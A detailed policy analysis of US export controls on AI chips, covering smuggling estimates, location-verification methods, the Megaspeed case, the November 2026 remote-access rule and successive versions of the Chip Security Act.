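The diversion estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI put that share between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators and journalists have found 80 percent of the smuggling, the total is about 190,000. The total rises to 600,000 if they have found 25 percent, and to 1.5 million if they have found 10 percent.

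The estimates are also not fully independent. Epoch AI modeled its dealer calculation on CNAS's, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024. CNAS (2025) based part of its work on 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Smuggling may also have changed since 2025. Epoch AI notes that authorities have disrupted several large operations and that the controls have loosened on paper. A Chinese company that can buy H200s under a license has less reason to smuggle them, though it may still want Blackwell chips.

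### From an alarm to a penalty

A location alarm would start an investigation. If repeated challenges, the owner's explanation and an inspector's visit did not account for the chip, investigators would use the registry and sales records to find out who last held it and what else the same companies bought. BIS would then decide whether to stop further shipments, refuse a license, impose a civil penalty or refer the case to the Justice Department.

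BIS can refuse a license because the risk of diversion is too high, without proving that the buyer broke the law, but a criminal conviction requires proof that a particular person broke it willfully. A missing chip doesn't show who moved it or what they knew, so prosecutors would still need evidence such as messages, payment records and witnesses. According to Epoch AI, a long time passed in the Super Micro case between BIS's hold on shipments to the buyer and the public indictment.

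The quickest benefit of tracking is likely to be stopping the next shipment. According to a Bloomberg report described in AI Frontiers, smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months, or about 300 chips a week at a steady pace. If the first chips that failed to reply to location checks had led BIS to halt sales after eight weeks, about 2,500 chips would have been shipped, and the halt would have stopped the other 5,500.

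In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald described a common smuggling method in which a shell company or distributor legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. An alarm from these chips would come too late to recover them or question the company, but it could lead BIS to the seller and to other buyers with the same address or directors.

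Leads from tracking are useful only if somebody follows them up. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS was not effectively monitoring its post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. In the open cases the auditors reviewed, BIS managers had not made sure the checks took place. Since BIS has not kept track of the few checks it orders now, it would need more staff and better procedures before it could handle thousands of alarms.

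### CSET's comparison of methods

In an October 2026 CSET assessment, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined whether location verification would improve enforcement. They sorted the methods into five groups and tested them against four criteria. A method's result had to be verifiable (BIS can confirm it), accurate (precise enough to use), secure (a smuggler cannot easily fake it) and repeatable (BIS can obtain it again later).

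| Group | Does it meet all four criteria? | An obvious way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Yes | Install convincing replicas |
| Mail-in inspections | No | Send a different chip with the right label |
| Video inspections | No | Film a replica or fake the picture |
| Inventory management tools | No | Alter the reports on the owner's server |
| Geolocation | Only delay-based checks | Fake satellite signals, or relay traffic through another network |

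Feldgoise told Tavenner that every method that failed did so on security, and that some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. Among geolocation methods, CSET rejected satellite positioning and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. It accepted delay-based checks. Voltgrid News puts their best accuracy at about 20 miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China.

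CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could qualify as a delay-based check only if the GPU itself signs the timed reply. Otherwise it is closer to an inventory tool.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of the two accepted methods, delay-based checks and inspections, and the number of diverted chips each could be expected to detect. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than delay-based checks, so CSET favors delay-based checks, supplemented by inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

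The number of scenarios is little evidence that they are realistic, since ten uncertain quantities with five possible values each would produce 9.8 million combinations. The ranking is the same in every scenario, so it does not depend on any one choice within the ranges tested, but all the scenarios could share a mistaken assumption about smugglers. The comparison also does not show whether detecting a chip is worth the cost, and Feldgoise acknowledges that delay-based checks have serious limitations.

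### True and false alarms

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if diversion is rare. Suppose BIS checks 1,000,000 chips, of which 5 percent, or 50,000, have been diverted. The check flags 90 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

true alarms = 50,000 × 0.90 = 45,000

false alarms = 950,000 × 0.01 = 9,500

About 83 percent of the 54,500 alarms are true, and the check misses 5,000 diverted chips. The balance changes quickly when diversion is less common:

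| Share diverted | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83 percent |
| 1 percent | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 900 | 9,990 | 8 percent |

BIS should weigh each alarm according to where the chip was sent. A chip that stops reporting deserves more suspicion if it was sold through an unknown reseller in a smuggling hub than if it is at a national laboratory. If enforcement reduced smuggling, a larger share of alarms would be false, because broken networks would continue to set them off.

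Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If 1 percent of legitimate chips failed at random each week, BIS would get 9,500 false alarms a week. Requiring two failures in a row would cut that to 95 if the failures were independent, but chips in a badly configured data center would fail every time. The data center's owner could explain thousands of false alarms at once, so BIS should investigate by site rather than by chip.

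A rough calculation with figures from other studies supports CSET's ranking. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for running a network of landmark servers is $12.5 million a year. Fist and Grunewald's 2023 proposal for random inspections would cost at most $12 million a year for 30,000 chips, or $400 per chip. If 5 percent of chips were diverted, those inspections would find about 1,500 missing chips, at a cost of $8,000 per missing chip. Running the landmark network and then inspecting all 54,500 flagged chips at $400 each would cost about $34 million and confirm 45,000 diversions, or roughly $760 per diverted chip.

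This leaves out owners' costs and assumes that BIS could hire enough inspectors. It also assumes a 90 percent detection rate, which nobody has measured on smuggled chips. But random inspections would be the cheaper way to find missing chips only if the detection rate were far lower.

### What tracking would have shown about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025, is a useful test case for tracking because the dispute is partly about how many chips it has. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which is about 50,000 fewer. Epoch AI believes most of those 50,000 were Blackwell chips.

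Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips having gone to China, so the difference does not prove that they did. Megaspeed told the Associated Press that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business," according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (2026). The company has hired outside lawyers to investigate and says it has cooperated with BIS inspections.

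The official inquiries have not settled the matter. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, which the two departments confirmed in a joint statement on November 17, 2026. It has not announced any charges. Singapore began investigating possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. It questioned Alice Huang, whom it identified as Megaspeed's chief executive at the time, and found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime.

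Location checks would have narrowed the dispute. If the 86,000 chips had replied from their registered sites, investigators could have concentrated on the other 50,000:

- Chips still in boxes would have been silent, but Megaspeed could have produced them for an inspector.
- Chips that Megaspeed had moved to another site in Southeast Asia could have replied from there.
- Chips that it had sold to another company would have needed a sales record and a new registry entry.
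- Chips in China would have been silent or too slow, and Megaspeed would have been unable to produce them quickly.

Most of the missing chips could have supported this test if they were Blackwells, which can sign challenges. A deadline for each chip's first reply could also have exposed the gap while Megaspeed was still buying. The boxed servers that Nvidia's staff could not inspect would have been overdue for registration, and Nvidia could have refused further sales until Megaspeed switched them on or opened the boxes.

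But there were already warning signs, and investigators faced bigger problems. Singapore's corporate records show that Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion, and US officials were already investigating that year. Tracking would also have revealed little about who controlled the company. Kondi found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, and investigators would have to use company records to untangle it. Foreign cooperation was also difficult, and in this case Singapore complained that it received little help from the United States.

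### Renting chips without moving them

Even if every chip is where it should be, the chips could still serve Chinese customers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Such remote access is the largest gap in location tracking. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 GPUs in Malaysia can send its data and programs there over the internet and download the finished model without moving a chip.

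Until November 2026, such remote rentals were generally legal if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not plan a prohibited use. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude them, and so understate how much computing power Chinese companies could use outside the controls' intended reach. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes remote access as the easiest way around the chip controls.

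The United States may have had reasons to leave this route open that do not apply to smuggled chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that cloud rentals let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, preserved the market share of American cloud services and left the option of cutting off access later.

### The remote-access rule

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 largely ends that tolerance for overseas data centers. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will review applications case by case. BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

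Morrison Foerster explains that the 12-million-point threshold, about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, applies to the combined performance of linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources and work as one. An operator can therefore exceed the threshold even if each site is below it.

Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on social media. It is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

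Enforcing the rule depends mainly on information about customers. A cloud provider has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, including those that rent through a reseller, and measure how much computing power they receive together. BIS could audit billing and scheduling records, but a Chinese company could use a shell company in Singapore or split its work among several unrelated providers. Splitting the work would make it harder to train one large model.

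Chip tracking could show where the audits should start. A standalone site with 10,000 H200s can exceed the threshold, while one with 500 cannot. If a provider reported only 2,000 chips to the auditors but 10,000 responded to location checks from the site, BIS could ask who was using the other 8,000. Without such a count, a provider could keep two sets of customer records and show the auditors only one.

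The rule does not cover some remote access. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May that BIS has limited power over rentals from data centers in the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The November rule addresses overseas data centers, so it does not seem to change this.

If the rule works, it may also make location tracking more important, because Chinese companies that can no longer rent enough chips abroad will have a stronger reason to smuggle them.

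### Could tracking allow more exports?

Some supporters of tracking hope it would also let BIS approve more sales to countries such as Malaysia or Brazil. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Chip Security Act would make the United States more competitive. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes linking access to other features as well, such as limits on how fast chips can exchange data, which would make the chips less useful for training large models. It recommends phasing in the requirements because some features would take years to develop.

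Detecting a diversion does not reverse it, which weakens the case for tracking. Suppose BIS approves 100,000 extra chips for a country where 5 percent will be diverted, and location checks detect 90 percent of the diversions. BIS will miss only 500 of the 5,000 diverted chips, but China will still have gained all 5,000. Tracking reduces the number of chips China gains only if the prospect of detection deters smugglers or BIS stops later shipments in time.

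Smaller shipments would help limit losses from diversion. For an order of 100,000 chips, BIS could approve 10,000 and release the next 10,000 only after nearly all of the first batch had replied from the licensed site. A buyer that diverted its whole first batch would get no more, which would limit the loss to 10,000 chips. The delay would burden honest buyers with large projects, but BIS could shorten it for those with a good record.

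Buyers may not see tracked chips as a better offer. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government tracking mandate would push customer countries toward other suppliers. That argument is strongest where buyers can already get American chips without tracking. It is weaker in Malaysia and the four other countries where many buyers have needed a license since November 2026, because some of them might prefer a tracked chip to being refused a license.

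Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the publication Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and he doubted that it would continue to want this. Since then, BIS has relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China and tightened the rules on remote rental. If it approves large direct sales to China, locating the same chip models in Malaysia will matter less.

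Tracking could justify larger exports to intermediate countries under licenses that also require providers to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses. A license based on location alone would let a buyer keep all its chips in Johor and rent them to a company in Shenzhen. The November rule gives foreign governments a reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department says that if a country tolerates evasion, it may restrict imports from that country or require more licenses for chips sent there.

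## United States bills to require location verification

As of early December 2026, no US law requires the makers or owners of AI chips to verify where exported chips are. Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would do so, as part of the annual defense bill. The version introduced in May 2025 would have required every exported AI chip to have a way of verifying its location within six months of the bill becoming law. Later versions allow a year, accept an auditor's visit or a company's written assurance instead, and leave most of the important choices to the Commerce Department.

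### How the bill changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House with seven cosponsors from both parties. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, lists the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead and Senator Tom Cotton as sponsor of a Senate companion bill.

In July 2025, a proposed replacement text, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the deadline and added the alternatives to electronic location checks. Huizenga also drafted a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), as an amendment to that year's defense bill, but the measure did not become law.

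The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the Super Micro indictment a week earlier had given the effort new urgency. It also reported a voice vote, but Representative Bill Huizenga's office gives the result as 42–0. In June, Huizenga offered another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House defense bill for fiscal year 2027.

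| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What exported chips would need | A mechanism that verifies location | The same, but audits and company statements count | A mechanism that can reliably reveal illegal diversion | The same, within the limits of Commerce's own recommendations |
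| Reporting of suspected diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Commerce decides |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The June amendment is the best guide to the details, but it was the sponsor's proposal, and the text that House and Senate leaders negotiated for the defense bill could differ.

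### Which chips it covers

The June amendment applies to products in export classes 3A090 and 4A090, and to equally powerful products that BIS classifies under other headings, such as encryption equipment. Commerce would have to keep the definition limited to products "designed or marketed" for data centers. Ordinary processors would be exempt, as would chips that mainly direct network traffic.

Whether a chip is exempt depends on how its maker designs and sells it, so powerful gaming cards would be exempt even if somebody installed a thousand of them in a data center. The think tank CSIS notes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that an earlier draft also left out consumer hardware. The exemption spares makers from tracking millions of gaming computers but gives smugglers a reason to look for gaming cards that can do AI work.

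The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 that has been running in Malaysia since 2024 might therefore not need a mechanism until its owner sold it or sent it abroad. The requirement would not cover chips in the United States, including those a smuggler has bought but not yet shipped. Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company would have no duties unless they also designed the chips.

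### What counts as a chip security mechanism

The May 2025 bill defined a "chip security mechanism" only as a security measure in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one, but it required the mechanism to verify location. The June amendment gives four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company, its subsidiary or another organization that Commerce considers reliable;
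- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can show, "with significant confidence," that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

The company statements that the amendment calls "attestations" are declarations by people, not cryptographic proofs from chips. To use this option, a US company would have to show that it kept continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. The July 2025 draft did not mention repair or disposal, when someone can easily remove a working module by passing it off as broken. The amendment also newly allows statements from foreign organizations, but its continuous control condition refers only to US companies and their subsidiaries. Commerce would have to decide whether to hold foreign organizations to the same standard.

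Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company. For example, it could accept written statements from a large American cloud company but require signal timing from a new neocloud in Malaysia. That would put the strictest checks where smuggling is most likely. But Commerce could also accept periodic audits everywhere, in which case the bill would produce no electronic location data.

Under a set of limits at the end of the amendment, nothing in it may be construed to direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside an approved area) or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip. Commerce would therefore have no duty under this law to require such features, but the law would not forbid them. A future administration that wanted kill switches would have to find the authority elsewhere, and another clause preserves Commerce's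 existing powers under export-control law. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund overstates the limits when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches.

### Deadlines

Most of the deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law, but the two-year limit for requiring stronger mechanisms runs from the day Commerce completes its study of them. If the bill became law on December 31, 2026, and Commerce took all the time allowed, the June amendment would produce this timetable:

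| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft regulations | September 2027 |
| Final rule and basic requirement take effect | December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first study of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to | December 2030 |

Commerce would have about three months to collect comments on its draft, revise it and issue the final rule. That is a tight schedule for a disputed regulation, and Commerce could easily miss the deadline. It would also have to explain how companies could comply in countries whose privacy laws restrict sending data abroad.

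The basic requirement now also depends more on Commerce's own opinion. The March text required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable," but the June amendment requires it only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations that Commerce would send to Congress. If Commerce recommended nothing stronger than company statements, the amendment would not clearly require it to go further.

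Both texts also limit the basic requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already estimates location, so it would be hard to argue that no such technique existed. Physical fingerprints would probably have to wait for the later study.

### The duty to report diversion

The May 2025 bill would have required license holders to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong location, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The March 2026 text replaced this with a duty to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a "destination of concern." That term covers any country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any other country that Commerce adds. The June amendment keeps the March wording of the reporting duty but says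 the final rule "may" include it, whereas the March text required it.

The newer March text is stricter about chips that stop answering location checks. If 64 chips in Johor stopped answering, their exporter could argue under the May 2025 text that the lack of response was not credible information about anything. Under the March text, the exporter would have to report the failed checks once the owner had been given reasonable time to repair the system.

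But the newer wording covers fewer kinds of diversion. If a Malaysian company with a license sold the 64 chips to an unlicensed firm in Kuala Lumpur, the May 2025 text would have required an exporter who learned of the sale to report it. Under the later versions, a mechanism would only need to confirm that the chips were still in Malaysia. None of the versions would require a mechanism to detect a Chinese company renting the chips remotely, although the June amendment would have Commerce's first study look for ways to detect illegal access.

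### Studies of stronger mechanisms

The original bill gave Commerce a year to study additional mechanisms, including "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing) and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works. If Commerce found any of them appropriate, it would have had to require those within another two years.

The June amendment mentions neither of those methods. It focuses on preventing tampering and detecting diversion, though Commerce could add other methods to the study. Commerce would have to estimate each method's cost, its effect on performance, the new weaknesses it might create and how much smugglers would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. The last estimate would be especially useful because there is little evidence on the cost of evasion. Commerce would repeat the study annually for three years and would have to suggest ways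 to relax export controls for chips with stronger protection.

### Powers given to Commerce

Every version of the bill would let the Commerce Department verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. Such a record would be a registry, although the bill never uses the word.

The original bill would have let Commerce demand information for the record only from license holders. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting the chips, or in transferring them under a license. This is one of the few ways the bill has become stronger. The broader power could reach the distributors and resellers between Nvidia and the final customer, though Commerce would still struggle to compel those in uncooperative countries to comply.

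The CAIS Action Fund argues that the bill would not lead to government surveillance because companies would keep the location data unless they had a problem to report. Commerce might run the system that way, but its power to maintain a complete record would also allow it to hold the data itself.

Breaking the new rules would count as a violation of existing export-control law and carry the same penalties. Commerce could waive any requirement, but only if the mechanisms placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left American firms facing large volumes of untracked foreign chips that Commerce's other export powers had failed to address. It would have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis and 30 days' notice, up from seven days in the July 2025 draft.

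### Industry's objections and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main US chip trade group, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." A letter from technology and chip trade associations raises other objections, which the CAIS Action Fund sets out to rebut. The associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, and pointed out that many data centers are cut off from outside networks.

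But Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives working with him on technical questions had said the company could implement the measures. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about his account.

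Foster's recollection is modest evidence on its own, since he is promoting his own bill, but it fits Nvidia's other statements and actions. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop," and three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use its own location software.

The association is right that nobody has tested location checks on smugglers, or across millions of chips from several makers. Nvidia's software still cannot attest the H100 or H200, and smaller chip companies may have no equivalent. Calling the requirement "infeasible" is harder to defend, because a company could comply with the recent versions by letting auditors count its chips. Audits also address the objection about isolated data centers. The CAIS Action Fund also points out that a demand for proof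 at global scale before any deployment could never be met, because only deployment can provide that proof.

Cost may be a better argument for the industry. A cloud company with sites in ten countries would have to manage the checks, explain failures and keep records that its foreign competitors would not need. The June amendment would require the Commerce Department to analyze these costs before writing the rule.

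### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that without tracking, the United States must either restrict exports to every country where smuggling is common, which encourages honest buyers there to look for Chinese chips, or allow sales freely and accept that many chips will reach China. The CAIS Action Fund says verification would let the government permit sales to honest buyers and stop sales to the others. That would require BIS to act quickly on any alarms.

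Supporters also doubt that companies will solve the problem voluntarily. The CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, who said as White House AI adviser that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. Current law mostly punishes sellers for what they knew, whereas the Chip Security Act would make it harder for them not to know what happened to their chips.

FDD Action and the CAIS Action Fund are advocacy groups with no location product to sell. Nvidia, whose trade association opposes the bill, could be one of the companies that benefit most from it commercially. If Commerce accepted Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as a verification mechanism, Nvidia would already have a way to comply, while AMD and smaller companies would have to build or buy one.

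### Criticism that the bill is too weak

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, makes the opposite objection to the March text. Rehman argues that "periodic" audits are too predictable and that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The bill does not say how an audit should be scheduled, so Commerce could require random visits but would not have to. Even an audit announced a month ahead could meet the definition.

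Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long for a technology advancing so quickly, and assumes that pressure from the chip industry extended them. The objection to the deadlines has some merit, because at the seven-month doubling time Epoch AI estimated, the chip stock's computing power would grow by about 80 percent during the six months Congress added to the first deadline. Many of the new chips would stay in the United States, and owners could add location software to some of the rest later, but the bill would not clearly require this until the chips next changed hands.

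The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. Rehman would also make the record of chip locations compulsory, because it could later help verify compliance with an international treaty. This seems the most useful of the three changes. Commerce could correct a weak audit rule within months, but reconstructing years of unrecorded sales would be much harder.

### The route through the defense bill

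Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, so sponsors often attach bills to it that might not pass alone. In July 2026, a Senate leadership amendment to the NDAA included the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The other two were the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

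Companies continued to lobby against the package. In *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, Mills (2026) reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were asking the Trump administration to remove or soften the China provisions. The year before, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to strip another chip-export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his legislation.

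The 2026 bills have survived longer. Senator Tim Scott first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, confirms that the Chip Security Act is one of the three bills Scott cleared, and that his was the last approval needed. Leaders had not yet released the negotiated text, but Faisal describes the measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring," which suggests that the final version still offers alternatives to electronic checks. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said at the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged," but the versions published so far would not require this.

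Both houses still have to pass the defense bill. On the weekend after the hearing, Banks urged the Senate to pass it without delay, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

### The president's position

President Trump would then have to sign or veto the whole defense bill, because a president cannot strike out single provisions. The administration had taken no public position on the three chip bills by mid-July, and Trump's later remarks have mostly concerned sales to China, not tracking. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who say that Trump approved new curbs three times but that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held them up. Later in November, Trump said he might let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer chips had replaced them, EconoTimes reported.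 On December 1 he played down the proposed Blackwell restrictions and said of Huang, "We have to let him get back to business," according to *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026).

These remarks make a veto over location checks seem unlikely, but they give little indication of how strictly the administration would apply the law. That matters because Commerce would choose the mechanisms, write the rule and decide whether to keep a record. If Lutnick did delay curbs that the president had approved, implementation of a law that depends on the commerce secretary's initiative could also be slow.

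### Other bills that affect tracking

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the ban worked, Chinese buyers would have more reason to get those chips from smugglers, which would make location checks more valuable. Faisal reports that the bill also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers, which the Chip Security Act's mechanisms would not detect.

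Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report chip smuggling to BIS. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in 2025. An employee at a reseller might know who ordered a shipment and who forged the papers, which no signal from a chip can reveal. Tips could also expose a scheme before the chips left the country.

Before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act covers only tracking. He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and check that license before the chip could connect. This would make a smuggled chip much less useful to its buyer, but a fault in the licensing system could also shut down an honest customer's data center.

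## Privacy, sovereignty and abuse

Foster's plan for chips that need a license to run goes much further than checking where they are. A company in Malaysia might willingly confirm each week that its chips are still in the country but refuse a system that could switch them off, though critics often object to both ideas together. Malaysia's government might care most about who runs the check.

### What the data reveal

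A delay check needs to show only which chip replied and whether the reply came fast enough to place the chip in an approved region. Tao Burga told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal nothing about the customer's work, "not even where exactly the chip is." That is true if the nearest landmark server is hundreds of kilometers away, but a landmark in the same city can narrow the chip's position to tens of kilometers. Any landmark can also record the network address a reply came from.

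According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a secure device could obscure its exact position by delaying its reply. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur can answer a landmark in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, which places it within 500 kilometers at the speed of light in fiber. If it waits until 12 milliseconds, the radius grows to 1,200 kilometers, or 1,800 at the speed of light in a vacuum, and the area still excludes mainland China. The delay leaves a smaller margin for error, because a little congestion could then push the reply over the limit.

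Software that monitors a chip's power use and workload, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, collects more sensitive data than a location check does. If 10,000 GPUs ran at a steady full load for two months, their owner would probably be training a large model. The CAIS Action Fund accepts that power readings could reveal training schedules, and argues that a location check accurate to 50 miles is less intrusive. That argument is weaker for a data center that monitors its own power use and doesn't share the readings.

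Customer lists could reveal even more to a supplier, including which AI companies are about to expand. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must now give Nvidia their customers' names, and the capacity each customer needs, before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment.

Officials will also be tempted to ask for more than a chip's location, because BIS cannot enforce its remote-access rule without knowing who is using the chip. A yes-or-no location check protects privacy partly because it does not reveal the user.

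Hoefer warns that tracking could expose sensitive sites. The largest data centers are already visible by satellite, so the risk is greater for small ones, such as a few racks at an allied defense ministry. An inspection by a cleared official would be safer for such sites than regular network checks.

### A new route for attackers

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group that opposes the Chip Security Act, argues mainly that a mandatory mechanism could weaken the chips it is meant to protect. Chipmakers sell the same models to American hospitals, banks and armed forces, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism abroad could use it in the United States, and older chips might keep the flaw for years. The Center fears the attacker could read the chips' locations or, if the mechanism could also disable chips, shut down the systems that depend on them.

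Both the Center and Nvidia cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while still letting the government listen in. Only one commercial phone ever contained it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption and lock the government out, which is closer to spoofing a location check than to breaking into a chip. The Center wrongly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorized access through the back door.

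The CAIS Action Fund replies that a delay check would not give anyone access to a chip's data. Cloud providers already use attestation for security. The check would add software to time the exchange, and the chip's owner would control that software.

This answers the comparison with Clipper but not the whole objection. The CAIS Action Fund says the software would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities," but it could still introduce software vulnerabilities, because any new program that handles messages from a network can contain mistakes. Designers could reduce the risk by having the server initiate contact with the landmark, accept only challenges of a fixed length and pass nothing else to the chip.

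*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of ways to check compliance with AI rules, warns that correcting flaws in a chip's own security circuits could mean replacing millions of chips. Security flaws matter more in mechanisms that can do more. A stolen identity key would let someone fake a chip's location, but a flaw in a locking function could let someone stop the chip from working.

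The June 2026 amendment offered in the U.S. House of Representatives partly addresses this concern. It would not direct the Commerce Department to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. If Commerce later developed stronger mechanisms, it would have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and security risks.

### China's complaint about the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025). About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

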